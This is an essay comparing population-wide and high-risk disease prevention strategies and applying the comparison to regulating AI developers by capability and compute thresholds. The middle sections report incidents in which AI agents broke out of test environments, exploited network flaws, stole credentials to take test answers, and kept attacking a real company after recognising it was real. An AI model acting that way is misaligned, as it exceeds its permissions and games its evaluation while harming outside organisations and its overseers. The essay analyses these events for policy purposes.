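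Clofibrate, the cholesterol drug that Rose cited as a warning, had already shown this in practice. It caused about one fatal complication per thousand people a year, or one in 200 over five years, which is worse than the break-even rate in the example above. A patient with a high risk of a fatal heart attack might still accept those odds. If a drug with the same complication rate cut that risk by a fifth, it would prevent two deaths a year and cause one among a thousand people with a 1% annual risk, but among a thousand with a 0.2% annual risk it would prevent only 0.4 deaths a year and still cause one.

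A trial can easily miss a harm this rare. Imagine that 5,000 people take a drug for five years and 5,000 take a placebo, and that 0.5% of people in this age group die each year anyway. About 125 people would die in the placebo group and 150 in the drug group. Chance alone produces a gap of that size fairly often, so researchers could not tell from the trial whether the drug was killing people. Yet giving it to ten million people would cause 10,000 extra deaths a year.

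This is why Rose wanted stronger proof of safety for a new drug than for the removal of tobacco smoke. Removing an abnormal exposure returns people to conditions that there is some reason to presume safe, but there is no such presumption for a drug, a vaccine or even jogging. A measure that reaches many people can still add something new. Manuel and colleagues discuss a proposal that everybody over 55 take a "polypill" of six low-dose drugs, which its proposers thought could prevent 80% of coronary heart disease. The pill would reach a whole age group, as a population strategy does, but by Rose's reasoning it would need the stronger proof of safety.

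### Who turns up for screening

Kypridemos, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Cardiovascular screening to reduce the burden from cardiovascular disease*, compared an existing English screening programme with measures England might adopt. The programme, NHS Health Checks, invites adults aged 40 to 74 to have their risk assessed and offers treatment to those at high risk. The researchers simulated the English population and expected about 1.4 million new cases of heart disease and stroke from 2016 to 2030 without new measures.

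| Strategy | Cases prevented or postponed | Deaths prevented or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening everyone eligible | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| Screening only in the most deprived two-fifths of areas | 17,000 | 2,000 |
| Population-wide measures on diet and smoking | 67,000 | 8,000 |
| Population-wide measures plus screening in deprived areas | 82,000 | 9,000 |

The figures for screening are low because people drop out at each stage. Kypridemos and colleagues assumed that half of those invited attend. Of attenders with raised cholesterol and at least a 20% chance of disease within ten years, about 24% get a statin, and 80% of those stay on it. So about one in ten of the people who most need the drug end up taking it long term. That is below the 16% at which Manuel and colleagues' drug strategy matched a 2% fall in cholesterol, although the two models cover different groups of people.

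The population-wide measures were a tax on sugary drinks, compulsory salt reduction in processed food, subsidies for fruit and vegetables, and full compliance with the international treaty on tobacco control. Each was assumed to have a modest effect. The salt rules, for example, were assumed to lower average systolic pressure by 0.8 mm Hg, compared with Rose's 10. But the scenario also assumes that the government adopts all of these policies and that they work as earlier studies predicted. Kypridemos and colleagues acknowledge that commercial interests may oppose such taxes. They modelled screening on an existing programme, including its failings, but had no such record for the population-wide policies.

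This biases the comparison towards population measures, but probably not by enough to change which strategy did better. Universal screening would match the population measures only if they achieved less than 30% of their assumed effect. The dietary measures alone prevented about twice as many cases as screening.

Screening only the deprived areas prevented 17,000 cases, nearly as many as screening the whole country. Yet when the whole country had screening, those same areas accounted for fewer than 9,000 of the cases prevented, even though the assumed attendance was 50% both times. The difference seems to come from who attended. The simulation of national screening used the real programme's mix of participants, 70% of whom had a risk below 10%. The simulation for deprived areas used participants who were as much at risk as everyone eligible. If that explains the gap, persuading a more representative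 half of the eligible population to attend would roughly double what screening achieves there, without any better drug or test.

In this model the combined strategy prevents almost as many cases as its two parts added together. Vartiainen and colleagues found more overlap when they modelled men in rural Australia. Lowering everyone's cholesterol by 10% and blood pressure by 5% prevented 19.3% of cardiovascular events, and treating men with very high readings prevented 12.6%. Doing both prevented 24.1%, well below the sum of 31.9%, because the general fall had already taken many men below the treatment thresholds. For instance, the share with cholesterol of 6.5 mmol/L or more dropped from 15% to about 4%. Critics of Manuel and colleagues had also argued that population measures reduce the number of people who need drugs.

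The assumptions about reach and about the size of the shift go a long way towards explaining why these models disagree.

| Model | Share of the high-risk group treated | Change in the whole population | Strategy that prevented more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and colleagues | All | Cholesterol and blood pressure down 10% | Population, 45% of disease against 11% or 34% |
| Manuel and colleagues | All | Cholesterol down 2% | High-risk, by about seven times |
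| Vartiainen and colleagues | All | Cholesterol down 10%, blood pressure down 5% | Population, 19% of events against 13% |
| Kypridemos and colleagues | About a tenth, for statins | Small changes in diet, weight, blood pressure and smoking | Population, by about three and a half times |

### What the trials found

Trials avoid some of these assumptions. *A randomized non-pharmacological intervention study for prevention of ischaemic heart disease* (2003) describes the Danish trial Inter99, in which researchers drew two random samples from a population of 61,301 people, screened them for risk and gave lifestyle counselling to those at high risk. The larger sample, of 11,708 people, was also offered group counselling on matters such as smoking. Jørgensen, Jacobsen and colleagues found no effect on heart disease, stroke or deaths in the population after ten years (*Effect of screening and lifestyle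 counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease*, 2014). The trial offered no drugs, however, so it did not test the treatment that most of the models assume.

A later analysis linked to Inter99, *Need to combine individual strategies with population-level strategies* (2018), concluded that society-wide policies may be more efficient than treating people already at high risk. That may be right, but Inter99 did not test any such policies, so the failure of the strategy it did test is not evidence that they would have succeeded.

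*General health checks in adults for reducing morbidity and mortality from disease* (Krogsbøll, Jørgensen and Gøtzsche, 2019) pooled the trials of health checks for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. People offered checks had 0.98 times the heart disease risk of people not offered them (plausible range 0.94 to 1.03). Krogsbøll and colleagues also found no benefit for stroke or cardiovascular deaths, and concluded that general health checks are unlikely to be beneficial. Many of the trials are old, and Kypridemos and colleagues noted that nine of the 14 in an earlier version of the review took place before 1980, when doctors had few treatments to offer.

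These results are less damaging to screening than they look if one expected only a small benefit from it. In Kypridemos and colleagues' model, universal screening prevents about 1.4% of cases. A range from a 6% reduction to a 3% increase is consistent with both that effect and no effect, but it makes a large benefit from ordinary health checks very unlikely.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Population-wide impact of a pragmatic program to identify and manage individuals*, tested a programme that did include drugs. They trained doctors in 60 villages in northern China to find and treat people at high risk, and compared those villages with 60 others that had usual care. Over two years the doctors treated 5,654 people, whose systolic pressure fell by an average of 19.8 mm Hg. Separate staff measured random samples of about 40 older residents in each village before and after the programme.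 Average pressure in the treated villages rose by 1.0 mm Hg relative to the other villages, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Chen and colleagues explain this with arithmetic. Only about a third of residents in these age groups were at high risk, and more than half of those did not get regular care. A fall of 19.8 mm Hg in half of one-third of the residents lowers the average by 3.3 mm Hg at most. The real effect was probably smaller, because care improved in the comparison villages too. The share of residents with regular care rose only about 10 percentage points more in the programme villages than in the comparison villages. At 19.8 mm Hg each, that would lower the average by about 2 mm Hg.

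Some of the 19.8 mm Hg fall may also not be real. The doctors picked many patients because of a high reading, and people with an unusually high reading tend to have a lower one next time, treated or not. The share of patients taking blood pressure drugs rose only from 52% to 69%, which seems a modest increase for so large a fall. The doctors also kept the records themselves and received bonuses that depended on their performance.

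The programme may still have been useful. The trial's margin of error includes a fall of about 2 mm Hg, and Chen and colleagues had calculated that a lasting fall of 1.6 mm Hg would prevent one stroke in 12. Average blood pressure also understates the benefit of a high-risk strategy, since the same fall prevents more strokes among people at high risk than among everyone else.

### A review with a different "population" strategy

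In *Twenty years on from the introduction of the high risk strategy*, Feigin, Martins and colleagues (2023) searched the literature from 1990 to August 2023 for evidence on preventing stroke and heart disease. They found no randomised trial of the high-risk strategy as guidelines now define it, which is to calculate each person's risk and treat those above a threshold. The closest was the Million Hearts trial in the United States, which paid healthcare organisations to assess and reduce their patients' risk. First heart attacks and strokes fell, but the trial showed no such effect among the high-risk patients alone. A third of the organisations supplied no risk estimates, so the cause of the fall is unclear.

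Feigin and colleagues conclude that guidelines should stop relying on risk thresholds and that prevention should cover everyone at increased risk. They describe this as a return to Rose's population-wide strategy, which they define as identifying all at-risk individuals and treating them as appropriate. But Rose's strategy did not involve finding or treating particular people. Giving blood pressure drugs to many more people is closer to a high-risk strategy with a very low threshold. It still depends on doctors finding people and on people taking their pills, and it adds something new to healthy people's lives.

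Feigin and colleagues cite trials in which blood pressure drugs reduced risk by similar proportions in people with high and ordinary blood pressure. This is a good argument for treating more people, but it is not evidence that a salt tax works. Feigin and colleagues also recommend population-wide measures against poverty and harmful exposures, which the drug trials support only indirectly.

Evidence for population measures has its own weakness, because governments can hardly assign whole countries to a tobacco law at random. Capewell and Graham report that after Scotland banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2006, hospital admissions for heart attacks and related conditions fell by 14% among smokers and 21% among people who had never smoked. The larger fall among non-smokers fits the idea that the ban protected them from other people's smoke, though a before-and-after comparison can't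 rule out other causes.

Ahmadi and Lanphear (2022), in *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality*, combined 22 studies of why deaths from heart disease have fallen in rich countries since 1970. They attributed 48% of the fall to the population strategy and 42% to the clinical one. Estimates in the individual studies ranged from 19% to 73% for the population strategy and from 25% to 56% for the clinical one, so it is unclear which contributed more. They credited the population strategy with the reduction in risk factors such as smoking and cholesterol, but some of that reduction may have happened without any deliberate policy.

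### When each strategy has the advantage

The high-risk strategy needs harm to be concentrated in a group small enough to treat. The cut-off matters as much here as it did for alcohol. In Emberson and colleagues' model, doctors had to treat a quarter of middle-aged men to prevent a third of the disease. Ahern, Jones and colleagues (2008) simulated many combinations of cut-off, effect and cost, and found that targeting gave the best return when it covered everyone at or above the exposure where risk climbs most steeply. In their blood pressure example, cheap population measures gave more benefit for the money, but some targeted programmes with low cut-offs prevented more cases in total. A planner with a fixed budget could therefore reasonably choose differently from one with a fixed target for lives saved.

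Concentrated harm favors a targeted strategy only if someone can predict where the harm will fall. Ritchie, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Combined clinical, metabolomic, and polygenic scores for cardiovascular risk prediction*, added blood and genetic markers to a standard European risk score, using data on 297,463 British volunteers. When one person develops disease and another doesn't, the standard score ranks the first as riskier about 72% of the time. The extra markers raised this to about 74%. In a model of screening across the UK, this increased the number of events prevented per 100,000 people screened from 229 to 413. This is a projection, not a trial result, and better prediction doesn't solve the problem of attendance. But it suggests that modest improvements in prediction can prevent substantially more events when many people are close to the treatment threshold.

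Prediction can also fail because it covers only a short period. Feigin and colleagues give the example of an inactive 45-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 140/90. His risk over the next ten years is about 2.5%, so doctors following risk-based guidelines would not offer him blood pressure drugs. The researchers worry that a "low risk" result may also reassure him enough that he does nothing about his smoking.

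High-risk programmes may fall short most often because too few people take part. Kypridemos and colleagues assumed that half of those invited would attend, but Feigin and colleagues put the uptake of risk screening at only 17–20% even in countries such as England and Australia. When Australia began paying doctors A$85.60 for each long risk consultation, the number of assessments did not change. Structural measures avoid this problem because they change the environment or the supply, so the people affected do not have to choose to take part. For example, people eat less salt when manufacturers put less in bread. But such measures need a government willing to adopt them and companies that comply, and a population strategy that achieves only a 2% change is weak even if it reaches everybody.

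The cost and harm of a measure matter more when it is extended to people with less to gain. *Population Impact & Efficiency of Benefit‐Targeted Versus Risk‐Targeted Statin Prescribing* estimated that offering statins to everyone in its model would prevent 8.3% of cardiovascular events, and that doctors would have to treat 48 people for ten years to prevent one. Restricting statins to people with a ten-year risk above 7.5% would prevent 4.4% of events, with 21 people treated for each. Some people in the model were so unlikely to benefit that doctors would have to treat 2,100 of them to prevent one event. A drug with almost any side effect would do these people more harm than good, but a cheap measure that only removes a harmful exposure might still be worthwhile for them.

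By analogy, the side effects of an AI safety rule would include the money and staff time it takes from developers who were unlikely to cause serious harm. A rule that takes little of either from each developer could sensibly cover the whole field, but a more burdensome one would need either a threshold that exempts smaller developers or good evidence that they are dangerous too.

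## How concentrated is AI risk among a few developers?

Whether smaller developers are also dangerous depends on the type of harm. Losing control of an AI system, or of automated AI research, would probably require the most capable models. Much cybercrime requires only a model that is good enough, and the same may be true of biological misuse, such as help making a pathogen. Everyday harms include fraud, sexual deepfakes (faked sexual images of real people) and harm to vulnerable chatbot users. The way harm is spread across developers differs in each case, and so does the quality of the evidence.

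### Harm that needs the most capable models

Frontier developers are by definition the ones with the most capable models, so harm that depends on such models starts out concentrated among them. It is uncertain whether they will lose control of these models and how soon other developers will catch up.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal proxy. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and moved through OpenAI's research network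 to a machine with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, and used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to take the answers from its production database.

OpenAI had a chance to stop this earlier. As Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test could continue.

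Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model got into the real systems of an outside organisation, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a contractor's test environment was online by mistake. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the sixth, a newer research model scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

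These incidents are good evidence that capable agents can get out of a test environment without the staff in charge noticing. They are weaker evidence of the kind of loss of control that worries people most, where a system resists correction. The models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. Anthropic found no sign that a model had its own goal, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. Both companies had also switched off safeguards that they use on public products, and both say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behaviour.

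The two disclosures also differ in how much skill the break-ins took. OpenAI's models had to exploit previously unknown flaws to get out. Anthropic's had an open connection and used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, that models from developers behind the frontier could probably manage too. So escape from a test environment isn't only a frontier problem, although the most sophisticated case so far involved frontier models.

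The disclosures also don't show that frontier developers have more such incidents than anyone else. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but a developer that never searches its logs has nothing to disclose. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI's announcement, and the two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. If a less watchful company's agent had done the same thing, quite possibly nobody would know.

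Figures that include the number of runs help a little. Anthropic found that about one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in. Cross reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, saw agents take unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%). The difference between these rates is weak evidence about the models, because AISI counted any unauthorised action and Anthropic counted only break-ins. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that the agents in AISI's findings ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models, so we don't know how agents from developers behind the frontier would behave in the same test.

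How long this kind of risk stays concentrated depends on the capability lag, the time that followers or open-weight models take to match a frontier capability. Suppose three frontier developers reach some dangerous capability on the same day, nine followers reach it later, and every developer who has it runs the same small chance of disaster each month. If the lag is three months, the frontier developers carry all of the risk for those three months but only 31% of it over the first year. If the lag is seven months, they carry 44% of the first year's risk.

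| Lag | Frontier developer-months in year one | Follower developer-months in year one | Frontier share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 36 | 81 | 31% |
| 7 months | 36 | 45 | 44% |

The example could understate the frontier developers' share of the risk, because it assumes that the danger begins at a fixed capability level and then stays constant. By the time followers reach that level, the frontier developers will have moved on to stronger and perhaps more dangerous models. The example could also overstate the frontier share, because it assumes that followers are equally careful. If each follower ran twice the monthly risk, the frontier share at a three-month lag would fall to 18%.

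The gap may be wider for automated AI research than general test scores suggest. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and designing experiments. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those. The trial was small, with only one attempt at each task, but it supports the view that any danger from automated AI research will come from the frontier first.

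### Harm that needs only a good-enough model

Once a model can help with a crime, the risk of that crime depends on how soon an equally capable model becomes available without safeguards, and open-weight models are the obvious route. Further progress at the frontier makes no difference to that risk.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding the first publicly available closed model to match an open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

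In cybersecurity the lag seems to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rate the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025.

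| Estimate | Open-weight model and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general capability | 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking skill | 6–7 months |

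Some of the disagreement comes from the date on which the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. AISI compared release dates, while Lee and Barry measured how far behind the best open-weight model was on the date of their estimate, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for at least a month. On AISI's method, GLM-5.3's lag would be nearer five or six months.

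The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these estimates count from the closed model's public release. Frontier developers often have a capability privately before then, so the full lag is longer.

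Four to seven months is not much protection, particularly because open-weight models have weaker safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI simply asked again. Attacks are also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

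Criminals do use such models. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that, by November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running hacking frameworks that security testers had built for defensive work, using either cheap open models or closed models they had bought access to from illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

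The NCSC is well placed to know that the attacks are rising, but it does not report how many used open-weight models and how many used resold access. That breakdown would help show how concentrated the risk is, because open-weight models mostly come from developers behind the frontier, while resold access may well be to a frontier developer's model. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that ordinary good security would stop nearly everything it had seen. If the attacks require so little skill, many models may be capable enough to run them, including old ones that people have already downloaded.

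This kind of harm could still depend mostly on a few developers. A handful of companies make the leading open-weight models in these comparisons, and for each model, the company decides only once whether to publish the weights. But most of these companies are not ones that a frontier strategy would focus on.

Restricting frontier models can be worthwhile if defenders use the time before open-weight models catch up. A lag of several months lets defenders find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have anything similar, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June, roughly, that such restrictions are pointless. It was discussing Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had initially kept from general release because of its hacking ability. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC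 AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could do the same by about the middle of 2027, though AISI cautions that past lags may not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the latest advances.

Evidence on biological misuse is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of those with possible harmful uses. This suggests that the model lacks safeguards. It doesn't establish that the model would get an unskilled person through the laboratory work, so we can say only that it possibly would.

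### Everyday harm

In cases of harm to vulnerable users, the developer is usually easy to identify because it also runs the chatbot. OECD's *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026) summarises one of the worst cases. OpenAI's systems flagged an 18-year-old in British Columbia for violent tendencies, and the company closed her account but did not alert the police, citing a lack of evidence of an imminent threat. Months later she killed eight people and herself. Nobody can say whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings, but only the company running the service was in a position to make one. The companies that run the most popular chatbots are often frontier developers.

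Sexual deepfakes can also come from a single large product. TIME cites an estimate that xAI's Grok chatbot was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. Fraud is harder to trace, because victims of deepfake scams seldom learn which model made the video or voice. According to TIME, reports of malicious actors using AI, above all for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, the fastest growth of any category.

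The best-known breakdown by developer is MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts news-based reports from the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Among incidents since 2015 that involve the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10%. For almost half of all reported incidents, the developer is unknown. If OpenAI's 14% were a share of all incidents, its true share could be anywhere from 14% to about 60%, depending on who made the unidentified systems. The incidents with unknown developers are probably not a random sample, because the developer of an obscure or modified open-weight tool used in a scam is harder to identify than the developer of a branded chatbot.

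Those shares also count incidents going back to 2015, so they are a poor guide to each company's share in 2026. The technology has changed a great deal in that time. TIME notes that before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often, and that deepfake video has since overtaken all three combined.

### Why incident counts mislead

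OpenAI's place at the top of the list partly reflects how many people use ChatGPT. CIOL, a technology news site, points out that in this kind of data, tools with few users generate few reports. Suppose that a chatbot with 500 million users is involved in 50 incidents a year and another with 5 million users is involved in 5. The smaller one is ten times as dangerous per user, but the larger one does ten times as much harm. The raw count therefore correctly identifies the company where most of the harm occurs, but it would mislead someone looking for the careless developer. Rose's younger mothers similarly had most of the cases, although their individual risk was low.

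That defence of raw counts fails because the number of reports about an incident isn't proportional to the harm it causes. The AI Incident Database holds 45 reports about OpenAI and the British Columbia shooting, but three about a browser extension that allegedly collected people's private conversations with several chatbots and passed them to data brokers. A mass killing naturally gets more coverage, but less visible harms with many victims may get so little that they never enter the database. A story about a famous company is also easier to sell than one about an unknown developer.

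Incident records also have a language gap. The AI Incident Database (2026) reports that its editor went back through news from south-eastern Europe and the Balkans to find incidents it had missed, and that its entries are always a fraction of what happens. Followers whose users mostly speak languages other than English are therefore likely to look safer than they are.

Counts also depend on what qualifies as one incident. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. At the estimated rate, Grok would have produced about 45 times that many sexualised images in an hour, yet an archive may record the whole episode as one incident or a few. The database has one entry for the package that Mythos 5 uploaded and one for a user who tricked a Grok-linked trading bot into sending $200,000 in tokens. It lists both xAI and a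 second company, Bankr, as developers in the trading case, so the same loss counts against two companies. Its entries for xAI also include gas turbines that allegedly ran without permits at a data centre, which is a real grievance but is unrelated to how safely the company trained its models.

MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes patterns in its data as indicative only, because reporting is voluntary. MIT also automates the sorting of incidents. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares a language model's ratings with those of human experts on only ten incidents, which is enough to find obvious faults but too few to measure how often the ratings are wrong.

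Abraham and colleagues want usage figures alongside incident reports. These figures would at least show whether a developer has many reported incidents because its products are popular or because it is careless, but they would be hard to get for open-weight models.

### Weighting by severity

A perfect count would still treat a stolen password and a pandemic as one case each. Someone who wants to reduce total harm has to multiply the probability of each outcome by its severity and add up the results:

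expected harm = Σ probability × severity

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this can change. Suppose cybercrime and everyday harm from AI together do damage equivalent to 2,000 deaths a year, and frontier developers account for 30% of it. Suppose also that each year there is some chance of a loss of control that kills 100 million people, and that frontier developers account for 90% of that chance.

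| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Expected harm in total | Frontier developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 102,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 2,100 | 33% |

Frontier developers account for about 30% of cases in every row, because very rare catastrophes add almost nothing to the count, but their share of expected harm ranges from a third to nearly nine-tenths. Two people could agree on every recorded incident and still disagree about where most of the risk lies, because one thinks a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and the other thinks 1 in a million.

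Experience will not settle that disagreement soon. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 90% chance of getting through a century without one, so a few quiet years are almost equally likely on either view. The escapes of 2026 make it more believable that a developer could lose track of a capable agent, but they don't show how often that would end in disaster. People have to rely on judgement, and sceptics fairly complain that a large enough imagined death toll can dominate the calculation even when its probability is very doubtful.

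Weighting by severity doesn't automatically favour a frontier strategy, either. If an open-weight model is good enough to help someone start a pandemic, frontier developers might account for only 10% of the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of such a pandemic, also killing 100 million people, to the first row would then reduce their share of all expected harm from 89% to 50%. The argument for concentrating on the frontier therefore requires evidence that the worst catastrophes depend on the most capable models, not just that a catastrophe is possible. Nobody has shown this dependence for biology.

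A similar dispute is already under way over cyberattacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Claude Mythos fell into criminal hands. Lambert had disagreed because he thought GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos, yet there was little sign of unusual damage more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A rush of serious software flaws in October made him more nervous, but he largely stood by his position. He expects the software industry to face expensive and disruptive work but not collapse, and points out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack.

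His test was probably premature. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking skill and the preview version of Mythos scored 165, although some scores on that index rest on only a few tests. Attackers also need time to build tools around a new model. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws coming to light. The NCSC described its marked rise only three weeks later.

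If Lambert is right, open-weight models will cause many moderate losses, but software companies and their customers could prevent most of them by patching faster. If Wiblin is right, a single release by a follower could do more damage than all the incidents in the archives, so the few companies that publish the strongest open-weight models deserve as much attention as the frontier developers.

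## Can the riskiest developers be identified, and does extra oversight of them work?

A frontier strategy has two stages, like medical screening. Regulators have to find the developers most likely to cause serious harm, and then extra oversight has to make those developers safer. Either stage can fail on its own. In the Inter99 trial, counselling people identified as high-risk did not reduce heart disease. England's health checks can lead to prescriptions for effective drugs, but in the model of that programme, few of the people who most needed a statin took one long term.

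### Judging a cut-off as a screening test

Epidemiologists describe a screening test with three figures. Its sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. Its predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the condition. In the heart disease study that Rose cited, the sensitivity was only 12%, because the high-risk group had that share of the heart attacks. The predictive value was 22%, the share of men in that group who had an attack within five years.

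A coverage threshold is a screening test for developers. In a hypothetical field of 40 developers, ten could build a model that does serious harm, and there are two possible cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Developers it covers | Dangerous developers it covers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 5 | 50% | 97% | 83% |
| Low | 18 | 9 | 90% | 70% | 50% |

Which cut-off is better depends on what the law requires. If companies only have to publish a safety plan, covering four more dangerous developers is worth eight more needless plans. If each company has to host a team of outside evaluators, half of the teams under the low cut-off would be at developers that aren't dangerous, and there may not be enough qualified people to staff them. The percentages also give every dangerous developer equal weight, when one of them might account for most of the risk.

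Regulators can check whether a cut-off picks out the most capable developers, but they have to assume that these are also the most dangerous. Nobody can test that assumption by waiting to see which developers cause catastrophes, the way a cardiologist can check a test by waiting to see which patients have heart attacks. None of the cut-offs in current law measures how careful a developer is.

### The thresholds in current law

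Three laws single out developers of the most advanced models. All three start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on "systemic risk" | Those with a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations, or one that the European Commission designates | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
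| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | All: publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. Large companies: publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's large companies | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident and a new state office in charge | Signed in December 2025 and since amended; takes effect in January 2027 |

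The European law has the heaviest penalties. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe the heaviest duties. The American laws may not last in their present form. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reported on 30 November that states have led AI regulation so far and that Washington is still debating whether federal law should override theirs.

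Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to guess to some extent which companies exceed each threshold. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters a model uses at each step and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, for a model that was close to the frontier when it was released. Z.ai's published figures for GLM-5, 40 billion parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, give about 6.8 × 10²⁴. Its successor GLM-5.3, which trails the frontier by six or seven months at hacking, would exceed the European threshold only if its training took almost 50% more compute than GLM-5's. It may well have, but outsiders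 can't easily check.

| Cut-off | Developers it probably covers | Capable developers it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | All frontier developers and the larger followers, perhaps a dozen or more companies | Followers that train efficiently, unless the Commission designates their models |
| 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and probably a few others | Most open-weight developers, and well-funded start-ups with little revenue |

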